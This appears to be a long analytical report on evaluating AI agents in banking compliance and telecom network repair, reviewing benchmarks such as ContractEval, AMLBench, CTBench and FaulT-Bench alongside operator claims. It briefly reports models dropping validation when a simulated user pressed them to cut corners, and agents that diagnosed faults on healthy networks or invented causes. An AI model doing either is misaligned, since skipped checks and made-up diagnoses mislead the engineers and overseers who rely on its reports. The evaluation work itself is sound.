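Much of the testing on contracts builds on the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD), which Dan Hendrycks and three co-authors published in 2021. It consists of real contracts from US regulatory filings. Supervised by experienced lawyers, law students with 70 to 100 hours of special training marked 41 types of clause in them.

*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 4,128 questions about 102 of these contracts, such as whether either party's liability is unlimited. The model had to quote the relevant sentences or reply that there were none. For about 70% of the questions, there were none. A quotation counted as correct only if it covered the whole passage the students had marked.

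The best model, GPT-4.1 mini, had an F1 score of 0.644. Liu and colleagues also report a version of the score that gives more weight to recall, and the two scores together imply a precision of about 59% and a recall of about 70%. The model wrongly marked only 7% of the clauses as absent, so most of its misses were incomplete or mistaken quotations. An incomplete quotation can still lead a lawyer to the right page, so the recall figure somewhat understates the model's usefulness.

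The results for individual clause types are more worrying. GPT-4.1 mini scored around 0.9 on party names and governing law, but close to zero on unlimited liability, joint ownership of intellectual property and the notice needed to stop a contract from renewing. These clauses are rare, but missing one can be very expensive. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so a bank should not treat these scores as current, but it should still ask for results by clause type.

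The compliance-review task in *AppSci-Bench* requires an agent to find policy breaches in a document meant for customers, quote the offending words and name the rule they break. Agents built by two people, each working with an AI coding assistant, scored 0.43 and 0.66 on 50 test cases, while three agents built by Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.35. The score combines several measures, so 0.66 does not mean that the agent found 66% of the breaches.

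Invoice checking was easier for the people building agents. Both of their agents scored 0.99 on 60 supplier invoices, while agents built by Opus 4.8 averaged 0.72. Agents built by the newer Claude Opus 5 scored 97% in one setup and 26% in another that encouraged the model to keep refining its agent. Srivastava and colleagues took the lowest score for each invoice across three separately built agents, so one bad build could account for much of the drop. The gap is still a strong reason for a bank to test the finished agent rather than rely on scores for the model inside it.

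Whitehouse and colleagues, who work for the legal software vendor Onit, compared six models with lawyers and billing specialists. The reviewers had to apply a set of billing rules to 50 invoices containing 492 charges, then approve or dispute each invoice. These are some of the results:

| Reviewer | Correct decisions on invoices | F1 on individual charges |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92% | 0.81 |
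| GPT-4o | 92% | 0.63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | 0.52 |
| Experienced lawyers | 72% | 0.43 |
| Early-career lawyers | 70% | 0.40 |
| Experienced non-lawyers | 68% | 0.37 |

GPT-4o matched Gemini on whole invoices but did much worse on individual charges. One bad charge is enough to justify disputing an invoice, so a model that finds only one of three is right to dispute the invoice but misses the other two. The score on individual charges is therefore more useful to a bank that wants its money back.

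The comparison probably overstates how well the models perform relative to people. The people had one timed pass at a batch of invoices, without the background they would normally have about the legal work. The researchers also adjusted the prompts repeatedly to improve accuracy, and if they did so on the same 50 invoices, the models' scores are too high. The sample is also small. A score of 92% means a model got 46 of the 50 invoices right, which is compatible with a true accuracy between 81% and 97%.

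Even so, the experienced lawyers scored 72%, which is a good reason not to assume that human review is accurate. It also suggests that old human decisions on invoices would make a poor answer key for testing an agent.

### News screening

*An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, University of Luxembourg, 2026) tests an agent that searches the web for bad news about a person. The agent retrieves the first ten search results and splits the pages into passages. A language model then scores each page from 0 to 1 on whether it describes a person with the right name, how negative the description is, and how risky the person's activity is. The model then combines the evidence into one risk score, also from 0 to 1, with a written explanation.

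The researchers used four groups of people whose risk they could estimate in advance. Prolific computer scientists served as the low-risk group. The others were people who hold or have held prominent public office, people on financial regulators' watchlists, and people under US sanctions. The average risk scores were:

| Group | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
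| Public officials | 0.073 | 0.087 | 0.063 |
| Regulatory watchlists | 0.179 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| Sanctioned people | 0.863 | 0.819 | 0.730 |

All three models ranked the groups in the expected order, but the study gives no sample size, recall or false-alarm rate. A bank has to choose a score above which a human reviewer investigates, and average scores do not show how many people that threshold would wrongly flag or miss.

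Scores cannot be negative, so the watchlist group's average of 0.179 means that at most 36% of the group can have scored 0.5 or higher. If a bank set its threshold at 0.5, the agent would fail to flag at least 64% of people whom a regulator had warned about, fined or restricted. Some of these people may never have appeared in the news, so these may not all be errors by the agent. The result is still much less reassuring than the gap in scores between computer scientists and sanctioned people.

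That gap is also the easiest one to find. Banks already check customers against sanctions lists, and a web search for a sanctioned person is likely to bring up the sanctions themselves, while search results for well-published academics are full of their own papers. A harder test would use innocent people who share a name with a criminal, as with the bank that has eleven customers called Maria Santos. The agent's standard identity question is whether the page describes a person with that name. This might not help much there, because the answer is yes for a page about any Maria Santos.

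Chernakov and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has trouble with people who share a name, misses anything the search engine ranks too low, and covers only English-language sources. Banks seem to have had similar trouble with names. According to CafeF's *McKinsey*, a news report on a study by the consultancy, agents do better on tasks they can check against data than on judgements such as whether bad news is about the right person.

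### Tracing laundered funds

*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could follow stolen cryptocurrency through real transactions. It used 24 cases from 2018 to 2025, with 5.05 million transfer records from the Ethereum blockchain. The agent started with a few known transfers, looked up the accounts involved and decided which money to follow next. It then submitted a list of the transfers it considered part of the case. The researchers compared these lists with annotations from two earlier studies of cryptocurrency laundering.

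They ran GPT-6 Astra once on each case, with a limit of 50 rounds of queries. Averaged over the 24 cases, precision was 80.8% and recall was 59.7%. Individual cases varied enormously:

| Case | Laundering transfers in the answer key | Transfers the agent listed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium Finance | 45 | 45 | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Bitpoint | 52 | 648 | 7.6% | 94.2% |
| BadgerDAO | 189 | 6 | 16.7% | 0.5% |
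| Vulcan Forged | 1,090 | 712 | 100.0% | 65.3% |
| PlusToken | 48,074 | 903 | 100.0% | 1.9% |
| Bybit | 199,518 | 2,085 | 94.2% | 1.0% |
| Upbit | 431,719 | 1,800 | 85.2% | 0.4% |

The average recall of 59.7% gives each case equal weight, so Uranium Finance counts as much as Upbit. Across all cases combined, the agent found roughly 12,000 of 691,539 laundering transfers, or 1.7%. The average is a fair summary of how the agent does on a case of ordinary size, but it is badly misleading as a measure of how much of the laundering the agent uncovered.

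In the three largest cases, the agent retrieved fewer than 2.5% of the relevant transfers before it stopped. The limit of 50 rounds probably explains some of this, though the Upbit investigation ended after only 34. In the BadgerDAO case, the agent retrieved all 189 relevant transfers but listed only the one it had been given as a starting clue. Recording what the agent retrieved as well as what it submitted helps testers tell whether it needs a better search plan or better instructions about what to report.

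Some of the misses may be due to the answer key rather than the agent. In a case called Lendf.Me, the agent saw but left out 193 relevant transfers, 192 of which had an amount of zero. A human investigator might well have left those out too.

These results transfer only partly to banks. Anyone can read all of a public blockchain, but a bank can't see where money goes after it moves to an account elsewhere. The agent also knew from the start that a crime had taken place. Neither this study nor the news-screening study measures how well agents decide whether an ordinary alert is suspicious, which is the task in the example with 10,000 alerts.

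### Repeating the test

A bank should rerun the whole test whenever the model changes. Fu and colleagues compared four models on the Bybit case, with three runs each. GPT-5.6 Sol had slightly higher precision than GPT-6 Astra (93.5% against 91.6%) and retrieved slightly more of the relevant transfers, but its final list included less than 5% of the relevant transfers it had retrieved, compared with 52% for Astra. A bank that switched from Astra to Sol and rechecked only precision would see a small improvement and miss a fall of about 90% in the number of laundering transfers the agent reported.

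Changes to the prompt, the tools or the document store can have similar effects. A full test may be too slow to run after every small edit, so a bank could run a short set of hard cases each time and the full test before each release.

Each case also needs several runs, because an agent can give different answers to the same file. McKinsey reviewed published evaluations and found that consistency between repeated runs ranged from 72% to 100%, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*.

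The same article describes a bank that ran ten evaluations of its customer onboarding process. It measured accuracy, consistency, time and cost, and set minimum scores of 80% for accuracy and 70% for consistency. These minimums might be reasonable for onboarding, depending on what counts as an error, but they would be almost useless for reviewing alerts. An agent that closes every alert would easily meet both, because most alerts are harmless and its answer never changes. A bank testing an alert agent needs to set a minimum recall and a maximum false-alarm rate.

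There may also be pressure to skip the test. Srivastava and colleagues had a simulated business user push models to cut corners while building an agent. The models largely resisted open pushback but gave in on every measured attempt to make them drop validation. This is a good reason to make someone outside the project responsible for the test.

### What banks and consultants report

McKinsey's figures are the most substantial from live use. According to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*, McKinsey has seen banks cut the human time spent on transaction-monitoring investigations by more than 40%. Its October 2026 report also found that the agents' reports were more complete than the analysts' when measured against a predefined checklist. In 2025, McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* put the productivity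 gain from AI tools that only assist investigators at 15 to 20%. A 40% cut in time lets the same staff handle about 67% more cases, which would be a much larger gain.

The evidence comes from McKinsey's own client work. According to CafeF, McKinsey's related study of customer checks relies mostly on projects at European banks in 2025 and 2026, where productivity roughly doubled and quality stayed the same or improved. McKinsey sells this kind of project, and banks whose projects failed are less likely to appear in its results. The time saving is still plausible, because gathering records and drafting reports is slow work that agents do quickly.

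A completeness checklist can show that a report covers the customer's source of funds, the period under review and the other parties to the payments, but not that any of this information is correct. If a student receives nine cash deposits in a week and an agent wrongly attributes them to the student's wages, the report still counts as complete because the source of funds is filled in. An analyst who leaves that field blank because nothing in the file explains the deposits gets a lower score, even though the analyst's report is more accurate.

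Language models are very good at filling in every field, so a checklist is likely to favour them. McKinsey does report that the agents link claims to their source data, which makes the reports easier to verify. A better comparison would have reviewers who don't know who or what wrote each report follow those links, mark each claim as right or wrong, and decide whether the claims support the conclusion.

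Claims about false alarms have a similar gap. KPMG's *Scaling agentic AI in financial compliance*, which draws on interviews, reports that agents eliminate 80 to 90% of false alarms in sanctions screening. Without the recall, readers can't tell how many real cases those agents miss. The agent in the example with 10,000 alerts closes 90% of the harmless alerts and misses 10 suspicious ones, but another agent could close the same 90% and miss 100. Even closing 90% of all alerts at random would eliminate about 90% of the false alarms, but it would also miss about 90% of the real cases.

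A lower false-alarm rate alone does not appear to satisfy supervisors. Osman Saçarçelik, who is responsible for anti-money-laundering standards at Commerzbank, told Ifrim (2026), in *AI governance in AML compliance*, that they also ask why the system raised an alert in one case and not in another.

Other accuracy figures cover less than they seem to. The Paypers' *Kyndryl, Incore Bank, Google Cloud test agentic AI onboarding* reports an accuracy of "up to 99%" in a trial at Incore Bank, but only for extracting data from customers' documents. Oliver Wyman's *Reimagining Compliance With Agentic AI* claims that automation can improve the accuracy of risk detection "by as much as four times". Accuracy can quadruple only if it starts at 25% or lower, so either the starting point was very poor or the consultancy was measuring something else.

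A bank can get better evidence from a trial in which the agent works on live cases alongside its analysts but cannot close them. Reviewers then examine every case where the agent and the analyst disagree, plus a random sample of those where they agree. Without the sample, reviewers would miss any suspicious customers whom both the agent and the analyst had cleared.

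## How an agent finds and repairs a network fault

Some telecom operators run read-only agents alongside staff, while others let agents carry out repairs. Both kinds of agent detect a symptom, group the related alarms, query the equipment, and then form and test a theory of the cause. A read-only agent stops after proposing a change. An agent with write access may try the change on a simulated copy of the network, apply it, and then confirm that service has recovered or roll the change back.

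Suppose twelve masts in a valley slow down at six o'clock one evening. Two cables connect the valley to the rest of the network. That afternoon, a technician replaced a part in the router on the main cable and mistyped a setting, so the router stopped using that cable. The valley needs 6 gigabits per second, but the backup cable now carrying all its traffic can handle only 4. The right repair is to correct the setting.

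### Detecting the symptom and grouping the alarms

An agent learns of a problem from equipment alarms, performance measurements or a ticket written by a customer or a helpdesk. Tickets can be wrong. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) gave agents some tickets about faults that did not exist. In one, a helpdesk reported that an office's gateway (the router its computers use to reach the network) kept dropping out, though it was stable. Agents did well on accurate tickets. On healthy networks, they sometimes kept probing until they found a harmless condition to blame, and the worst of the three agents diagnosed a fault in 24% of those networks. An engineer who believes such a diagnosis wastes time on a working device, and an agent with permission to change the device might break it.

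Measurements can be out of date. Many network counters arrive as 15-minute averages, so a link that failed five minutes ago may still look healthy, and an agent may investigate a fault that has already cleared. The agent should take a fresh reading before diagnosing the fault and another before changing anything.

In the valley, all twelve masts and both routers may raise alarms. An agent that treats these as separate faults will start fourteen investigations. To group the alarms correctly, it needs a map of which parts of the network depend on which others. Ahmed Hafez, who leads network strategy at Deutsche Telekom, says that one service can depend on a chain of 20 or 30 functions, according to TelecomTV's *Data translation a massive hurdle for AI-native telcos, says DT’s Hafez*. A fault in one load balancer, which shares traffic among servers, can affect six services. Agents don't have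 this information unless the operator supplies it.

Grouping alarms only by time causes the opposite error. If a mast in the next valley happens to lose power at six o'clock, the agent may add it to the same incident, so nobody sends a crew to restore power.

### Querying the equipment

The agent next sends commands to routers and other devices and reads the replies. Each supplier has its own command language. To look something up, for example, an engineer types "show" on a Cisco router but "display" on a Huawei one. A single fault may involve equipment from several suppliers. *CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from real maintenance cases, which includes recorded replies from Huawei, Cisco and H3C devices.

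An agent that mixes up these two words gets an error message and can try again. Differences in how the devices behave are more dangerous when no error appears. A router may have two routes to the same place, one typed in by a technician and one learned from its neighbours through the routing protocol OSPF. By default, a Cisco router uses the typed route, while a Huawei router uses the learned one. An agent that applies Cisco's rule to a Huawei router will trace the traffic along the wrong path and look for the fault there.

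The data can be as confusing as the commands. Hafez says that Deutsche Telekom's core platform has systems from about 10 to 15 suppliers and that an operator's network produces 500 to 1,000 types of data. Some of these types have misleading names and no description, so only specialists with ten years in the field can interpret them.

Sometimes the agent cannot inspect the faulty device. Yan and colleagues separate cases where a permitted command reveals the fault from cases where the agent has to infer it from indirect evidence. If the agent cannot log in to the valley's main router, it can still see from the far end of the cable that no traffic is arriving. Either a wrong setting or a cut cable would explain that. The agent should report both possibilities and say what check would decide between them.

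### Finding the cause

A diagnosis has to be specific enough to act on. Yan and colleagues require the agent to name the device, the affected part (such as an interface or a route) and the cause. Faulty interfaces and links are the largest category of causes in their test but make up only 28% of the total, so an agent that always guessed this category would be wrong most of the time.

A typical error is to stop at the first visible symptom, which in the valley is the full backup cable. This diagnosis looks convincing because the cable really is full, but the fault on the main router caused it to fill. A longer chain between cause and symptom gives the agent more places to stop too soon.

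The agent can guard against this by working out what else would be true if its theory were right. If the valley had too much traffic, the main cable would be busy as well. But the cable is carrying nothing, so the theory is wrong and the agent has to keep looking.

An agent can also name the right cause without having checked it, and Yan and colleagues found that this happened often. An agent that sees a maintenance record from that afternoon might blame the technician's change without reading the router's settings. That guess is reasonable, and here it is correct. But if a digger had cut the cable an hour after the maintenance, the agent's report would look the same and be wrong. An engineer can tell a checked diagnosis from a guess only if the report includes the router's reply.

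### Proposing a change and rehearsing it

Suppose the agent has wrongly identified the full backup cable as the fault. It proposes to send the surplus 2 gigabits per second through a third cable, via the next town. A reading from 3 p.m. shows that this cable has 3 gigabits per second to spare, but by 6 p.m. it has only 1. The change would fix the valley's problem but overload the third cable by 1 gigabit per second. If the agent then checks only the valley's masts, it will miss the overload and record the repair as a success.

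Older automation also has to handle this problem. When a mast fails, T-Mobile's software spreads the traffic to avoid overloading the masts that take over, according to ISE Magazine's *T‑Mobile Strengthens Powerful Technology Arsenal for Hurricane and Wildfire Seasons*.

Hafez reduces the risk by giving the agent a finite list of safe actions, as he explained in TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native* (2025). This rules out the wildest mistakes. But rerouting 2 gigabits is safe at three o'clock and harmful at six, so the list probably also has to include the conditions under which each action is safe.

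The agent could catch the overload before customers notice it by first testing the change on a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the network. The copy has to be current, because the bad reroute would look safe on a twin that still holds the traffic from three o'clock. It also has to model the part of the network that the change affects, since a simulation of radio coverage will not reveal a routing mistake.

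The digital twins that operators have described seem to be mainly for planning. O2 Telefónica is developing a 3D model of its German network in which planners can simulate a change to an antenna's height, according to TelecomTV's *Digital twin puts O2 Telefónica mobile network on autopilot*. The Thai operator True uses the concept to assess improvements before physically deploying them and calls it a foundation for a future autonomous network, according to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026). Rehearsing an agent's repair during a live fault is harder, because the network is changing and customers are waiting.

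### Applying the change, then confirming it or rolling it back

In 2021, a single error in the configuration of internet routing disrupted Meta's services worldwide for six hours, according to Tseng and colleagues. An agent can limit the damage from a wrong setting by changing one device first and waiting for fresh measurements before changing the rest.

The agent may also share the network with other automation. For example, an energy-saving program might switch off a frequency band when a mast is quiet, while the agent switches bands on when a mast is congested. The agent switches on a second band, which halves the load on the first. The mast now counts as quiet, so the energy-saving program switches the second band off. The congestion returns, and the agent switches the band back on. Both systems are following their own rules correctly, and their logs contain only successful changes.

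This could plausibly happen in real networks. O2 Telefónica (2026) already controls frequency bands according to demand, which has cut electricity costs in its antenna network by around 10%. An agent with permission to relieve congestion there would change some of the same settings. To prevent the programs from repeatedly undoing each other's changes, the operator can let only one program control each setting or require a minimum wait before any program can reverse another's change.

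To confirm a repair, the agent should check that the original fault has gone and measure the service customers receive, including customers in neighbouring areas. The result can depend on when the agent checks. By midnight, demand in the valley falls to only 2 gigabits per second, which the backup cable can carry easily. An agent that checks then may conclude that its reroute restored service, although the main router is still misconfigured and the masts will slow down again on Wednesday evening.

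If the repair fails, the agent rolls it back. Restoring a full copy of the earlier configuration can erase changes that someone else has made since, so the agent should usually undo only its own change. Sometimes a bad change cuts the router off from the system that would send the rollback, so many routers offer a timed change, which reverts by itself unless the operator confirms it within a few minutes.

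### Which live systems advise and which act

Four operators have described systems that cover some or all of this loop:

| Operator | System | What it does | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| O2 Telefónica (Germany) | NOA | Advises engineers | In use |
| Deutsche Telekom | RAN Guardian | Adjusts the radio network around crowded events | In use since November 2025 |
| Deutsche Telekom | MINDR | Should diagnose and repair faults across the whole network | Tested, with first releases planned for 2026 |
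| Telstra (Australia) | Self-healing agent | Moves applications off failed hardware | Proof of concept |
| T-Mobile (US) | Self-organizing network | Adjusts antennas, power and traffic | In use for years, mostly older automation |

In announcing these systems, none of the four operators gave the number of actions that were wrong or that someone had to reverse.

O2 Telefónica's Network Operations Agent, or NOA, is the clearest example of an agent that advises. Engineers ask it about a fault, and it suggests which checks to run and which solutions have worked in similar cases. The engineers decide what to do. NOA can still make mistakes at any step up to the proposal. Its use of past cases is a particular risk because different faults can produce the same symptom, so a solution that worked before may be wrong for the current fault.

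O2 Telefónica has not published how often NOA's advice is right or how often engineers reject it. The rejection rate would be fairly easy to calculate, because engineers already have to accept or reject each suggestion. The company expects NOA to help raise the share of tickets processed fully automatically, but gives neither the current share nor a target.

NOA may not remain the company's only network agent. Amazon, which supplies some of the technology, reports that O2 Telefónica is building agents for the "clearance of incident tickets and alarms" in its core network. Clearance could mean closing an alarm after repairing the fault, which is useful, or closing it because it looks unimportant, which could hide a fault from the engineers.

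### RAN Guardian and MINDR

Unlike NOA, Deutsche Telekom's RAN (radio access network) Guardian can change the network. At the launch, Deutsche Telekom described three agents that work in stages. The first agent searches online directories and social media for public events in Germany, then estimates their size and location. The second assesses whether nearby antennas can handle the crowd, monitors them in real time and recommends measures if they come under strain. The third carries out the measures, for example by reallocating network resources, and records the results.

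Deutsche Telekom reported in February 2026 that in its first month, RAN Guardian triggered more than 100 remediation actions at Christmas markets. During Carnival that February, it identified around 130 events expected to draw more than 10,000 people each. It checked all 611 mobile sites serving those events and monitored most of the sites live. Only five sites, fewer than 1%, reached peak load, and RAN Guardian adjusted those five.

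This is easier than diagnosing an unexplained fault, because RAN Guardian has information about the crowd in advance and so has a likely cause before any mast slows down. A good record at Christmas markets would therefore be weak evidence of how well an agent could find the mistyped setting in the valley.

Deutsche Telekom's figures for the time saved have varied:

| Date of statement | Time before | Time with RAN Guardian |
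|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Roughly an hour | A few minutes |
| February 2026 | Hours | Around a minute |
| October 2026 | Several hours | About a minute |

The company may have measured different tasks, since the first figure refers to "processes" and the second to managing a major event. It does not explain why the baseline grew from one hour to several. A time saving is believable, because software can adjust an antenna much faster than a person can gather the data and do it by hand, but the size of the saving is less certain.

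It is also hard to tell how many of the actions worked. The load at a Christmas market falls when people go home, so a mast that recovers after an adjustment might have recovered anyway. Deutsche Telekom could compare adjusted masts with similar ones that it left alone, but has not published such a comparison.

Deutsche Telekom has not published which of RAN Guardian's actions need human approval. Most likely the agent makes routine capacity adjustments by itself and people approve anything more serious. In February the company wrote that RAN Guardian had triggered its actions autonomously, but in October Deutsche Telekom (2026) wrote that the agent "assists network management in implementing countermeasures". Hafez said in 2025 that the company lets agents decide on most actions, while a human team reviews what they do and can stop them at any point. Tomás (2026), in *Deutsche Telekom expands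 agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*, reports that the company still requires human approval for critical changes.

The company is trying to extend this approach from the radio network to the transport and core networks with MINDR (Multi-Agentic Intelligent Network Diagnostics and Remediation). Its specialized agents will combine data from all three networks, build a live picture of each service, look for root causes and support "controlled remediation". Unlike RAN Guardian, MINDR will have to find causes that nobody has predicted, and will need the map of connections that Hafez says agents lack.

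By February 2026, Deutsche Telekom had tested MINDR and planned the first production releases for later that year. Its October account of AI in day-to-day network operation covers RAN Guardian but doesn't mention MINDR, so it is unclear whether MINDR has gone live. The company hasn't published test results for MINDR or a list of the changes it will be able to make.

### Telstra's proof of concept

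Telstra (2026) has shown an agent completing most of the loop, but only as a proof of concept. The agent ran in a live "telco cloud", the data-centre computers that run an operator's network software. It detected an unplanned hardware outage and moved critical applications to healthy machines within minutes, where staff would have needed hours.

The software company Red Hat, one of Telstra's partners, describes two phases. In the first, the agent gathered data from several suppliers' systems and advised a human operator. In the second, it chose the remedy itself and triggered a separate automation program to carry it out. That program checks each action against written policies and the agent's permissions, and keeps a full record. These checks can block actions the agent isn't allowed to take, but they can't detect whether a permitted action is the right one for the fault.

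The remedy in this case, moving the application to a healthy machine, can restore service before anyone knows why the first machine failed, and a technician can investigate later. It would not help with a software fault, because the application would carry the fault to the new machine.

Telstra reports one successful recovery. It does not say how many attempts the team made, whether the agent ever moved a healthy application, or whether the team caused the outage for the demonstration. The result is good evidence that the loop can work on a live system, but doesn't show how often it would work.

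### T-Mobile's 30,000 changes

T-Mobile reports much larger numbers, but they almost certainly describe older automation. Salim Koudiri, a senior vice president at the company, says in Fierce Network's *MWC 2026* (2026) that its self-organizing network tools made close to 30,000 changes in three days when Winter Storm Fern hit the United States in January 2026. When a mast went down, the software calculated which neighbouring masts could cover the gap and tilted their antennas upward. The changes may not all have been to antennas, since T-Mobile's *T‑Mobile’s Readiness in Motion as Widespread Winter Storm Fern Approaches* (2026) also describes rerouting signals and making changes to extend battery life.

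T-Mobile calls this software AI-powered, but its descriptions don't suggest that a language model chose the changes. Self-organizing networks are familiar in the industry, and T-Mobile reports that its own tilted antennas more than 100,000 times during Hurricane Helene in 2024. The company has since added an AI layer, Dynamic CX, which uses a list of more than 40,000 smaller events to prepare the network for crowds, much as RAN Guardian does. T-Mobile's technology chief, John Saw, says in Fierce Network's *T-Mobile CTO* that Dynamic CX can also help in disasters, but he does not link it to the January storm.

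The storm still gives a sense of scale. Thirty thousand changes in three days is about seven a minute, far too many for a person to approve one by one. So operators were letting software change live networks without approving each change well before they had AI agents. But the older software makes a narrow set of calculated adjustments, while an agent can combine its tools in ways nobody has tested.

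T-Mobile's *Every Second Counts* (2026) reports that 68% of affected customers were back online within an hour and 98% within eight hours. The company credits the software with keeping sites running for more than 250,000 additional minutes. Repair crews and generators also helped restore service, so the reconnection figures do not show how much the software contributed. T-Mobile does not report how often an adjustment overloaded a neighbouring mast or left a gap in coverage elsewhere.

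A count of reversed changes could overstate the number of errors. Koudiri explains that a site may come back the next day while another fails, so the software keeps rebalancing the network. When the software tilts an antenna back down after a neighbouring site recovers, it reverses an earlier change that was not a mistake. To count errors, an operator has to record why each reversal happened.

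## Testing an agent's accuracy in network operation

Researchers test network agents away from live equipment because a mistake there could interrupt service. They let an agent query recorded replies from real devices, or build a working copy of a network in software and break it on purpose. In the published tests, agents do well when there is one visible fault and an accurate ticket. They do much worse when some evidence is hidden, several things have failed at once, or nothing is wrong.

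### Replayed, emulated and calculated networks

For a replay test, engineers record how each device answers each command during a fault. When the agent later sends one of those commands, software returns the recorded reply. The replies come from real equipment, quirks included, and the agent can't do any damage. Replay suits tests of diagnosis but not of repair, because the recorded replies stay the same whatever the agent changes. If an agent corrected the mistyped setting on the valley's main router, the next reply would still contain the mistake.

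An emulated network runs real routing software on ordinary computers. Testers inject a fault, for example by stopping a server or giving a computer the wrong address range, confirm that it has taken effect, and give the agent a ticket. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (2025) presents NIKA, a widely reused test bed of this kind, with 54 types of problem and 640 incidents. Changes have real effects in an emulated network, but the network is usually small and may not reproduce the differences between suppliers' equipment. Five of the eight networks in FaulT-Bench began as practice labs, mostly for Cisco equipment, and Tseng and colleagues had to rebuild them with other routing software.

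Testers can also calculate where traffic would go under a given set of configuration files, without running any devices. This works for networks with hundreds of routers.

The simplest tests give the model all the data at once. *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecom Root Cause Analysis (RCA)* (Zhou, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model reads measurements from a road where download speeds dropped and picks one of seven causes, such as an antenna tilted too far down. Guessing at random would be right 14% of the time. The model also doesn't have to decide what to look up, which is much of an agent's job.

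### CTBench and its scoring

Yan and colleagues at Huawei and Queen Mary University of London built CTBench, a replay test. Fifteen specialists with an average of 20 years' experience wrote its tasks from real maintenance cases. Other specialists then solved each task without seeing the answer, and the researchers kept it only if author and reviewer agreed. They kept 234 of the 359 candidate tasks, 154 of them after revision.

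In 126 tasks, the agent has to find the root causes of a problem. In the other 108, it has to reconstruct the path traffic takes between two points, device by device. Each agent had one attempt at each task:

| Who did the tasks | Root causes fully right | Expected evidence gathered | Paths fully right | Expected evidence gathered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 47.6% | 51.6% | 88.0% | 55.8% |
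| Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code | 34.9% | 26.8% | 32.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max in HermesAgent | 25.4% | 35.0% | 40.7% | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in HermesAgent | 17.5% | 41.1% | 26.9% | 21.5% |
| Human specialists | 81.0% | Not reported | 96.3% | Not reported |

Codex, Claude Code and HermesAgent are harnesses, the software around a model that runs its commands and keeps track of its work. The harness can affect accuracy a good deal. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reconstructed 29 paths correctly in HermesAgent and 29 in Codex, but only 16 in Claude Code. Some of Sonnet's poor result on paths may therefore be due to Claude Code.

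A root-cause answer counts as fully right only if it names the device, the affected part and the cause of every fault, and adds nothing else. If two ports have been shut down and the agent finds one, it scores zero, even though that finding would give an engineer a useful lead. This rule probably explains why GPT-5.5 got only 7% of interface-fault tasks fully right but scored 79% for naming the type of cause. The answer key has 60 shut-down ports spread over 28 tasks, so most tasks had more than one to find.

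The evidence score is the share of the specialists' key checks that the agent made on the right device and with the exact command. It can underrate an agent that reached the same conclusion another way. Suppose the specialists' key check in the valley is to read the main router's settings. An agent might instead establish that the cable is intact, the router is running, and the router has chosen the other route. These findings are reasonable evidence of a wrong setting, but they would earn no credit.

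Yan and colleagues tried to block such alternatives by returning a "permission denied" message when the agent sends a different command that would reveal the same evidence. This makes scoring more exact but the test less realistic, because a real router would have run the command. The agent may still be able to infer the cause from weaker evidence.

GPT-5.5 skipped at least one expected check in 47 of its 60 correct diagnoses. Some of these may have been guesses and others legitimate shortcuts. The evidence score can't distinguish the two, so a low score doesn't prove that the agent guessed. The score can also be too high, because an agent gets credit for running the right command even if it ignores the output.

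### Hidden evidence, several faults and extra computing

In 19 of the root-cause tasks, the agent couldn't see the decisive evidence directly and had to infer the fault. Yan and colleagues then reran the same 19 tasks with that evidence available:

| Model | Correct with indirect evidence | Correct with direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 19 | 14 of 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 14 of 19 | 14 of 19 |
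| Qwen3.7-Max | 7 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 of 19 | 9 of 19 |

Three of the four models did clearly better with direct evidence. Sonnet's score stayed steady, but with 19 tasks and one attempt at each, that could be luck. Rerunning the same tasks was important because these 19 seem to be easier than the rest in other respects. Sonnet solved only 28% of the other 107, where direct evidence was available from the start.

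Of the 126 root-cause tasks, 60 had more than one cause. In one, a firewall rule blocked a user, and a list of permitted addresses on another device also omitted that user. GPT-5.5 found the firewall rule and stopped. An engineer who acted on this diagnosis would fix the rule and find the user still disconnected.

Three specialists sorted the failed answers of two models by their main error:

| Main error | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.7-Max |
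|---|---|---|
| Missed at least one cause | 28 | 32 |
| Named the wrong kind of fault | 23 | 16 |
| Right kind of fault, wrong device or part | 13 | 18 |
| Added a cause that wasn't there | 1 | 16 |
| Gave no usable answer | 1 | 12 |
| Total | 66 | 94 |

A missed cause usually leads to a second round of troubleshooting. An invented cause may be worse, because someone could change equipment that was working. The two models differ more on this measure than their overall scores suggest.

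Scores were also lower on tasks with mixed equipment. GPT-5.5 solved 67% of the tasks that involved one supplier and one type of device, but 39% of the others. The two groups contained different tasks, so something other than the mix of equipment may explain some of the gap.

Sonnet used about 2.7 million tokens per root-cause task, nearly six times as many as GPT-5.5, but solved fewer tasks. This compares different models in different harnesses, so it doesn't show whether more computing would improve either model's results. Both ran at a medium reasoning setting and might have done better at a higher one.

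### Misleading tickets

Every root-cause task in CTBench contains a fault, so an agent never has to conclude that nothing is wrong. FaulT-Bench tests this in 72 of its 200 scenarios, in which the ticket reports a fault on a healthy network. In another 80, the ticket accurately describes a real fault. The remaining 48 have a real fault, but the ticket names the wrong device or cause.

Tseng and colleagues ran three agents three times on each scenario. Plain Claude Code and SADE, which adds written troubleshooting guides, both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, while ReAct used GPT-5. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 1, with 70% of the score for the diagnosis and 30% for the explanation.

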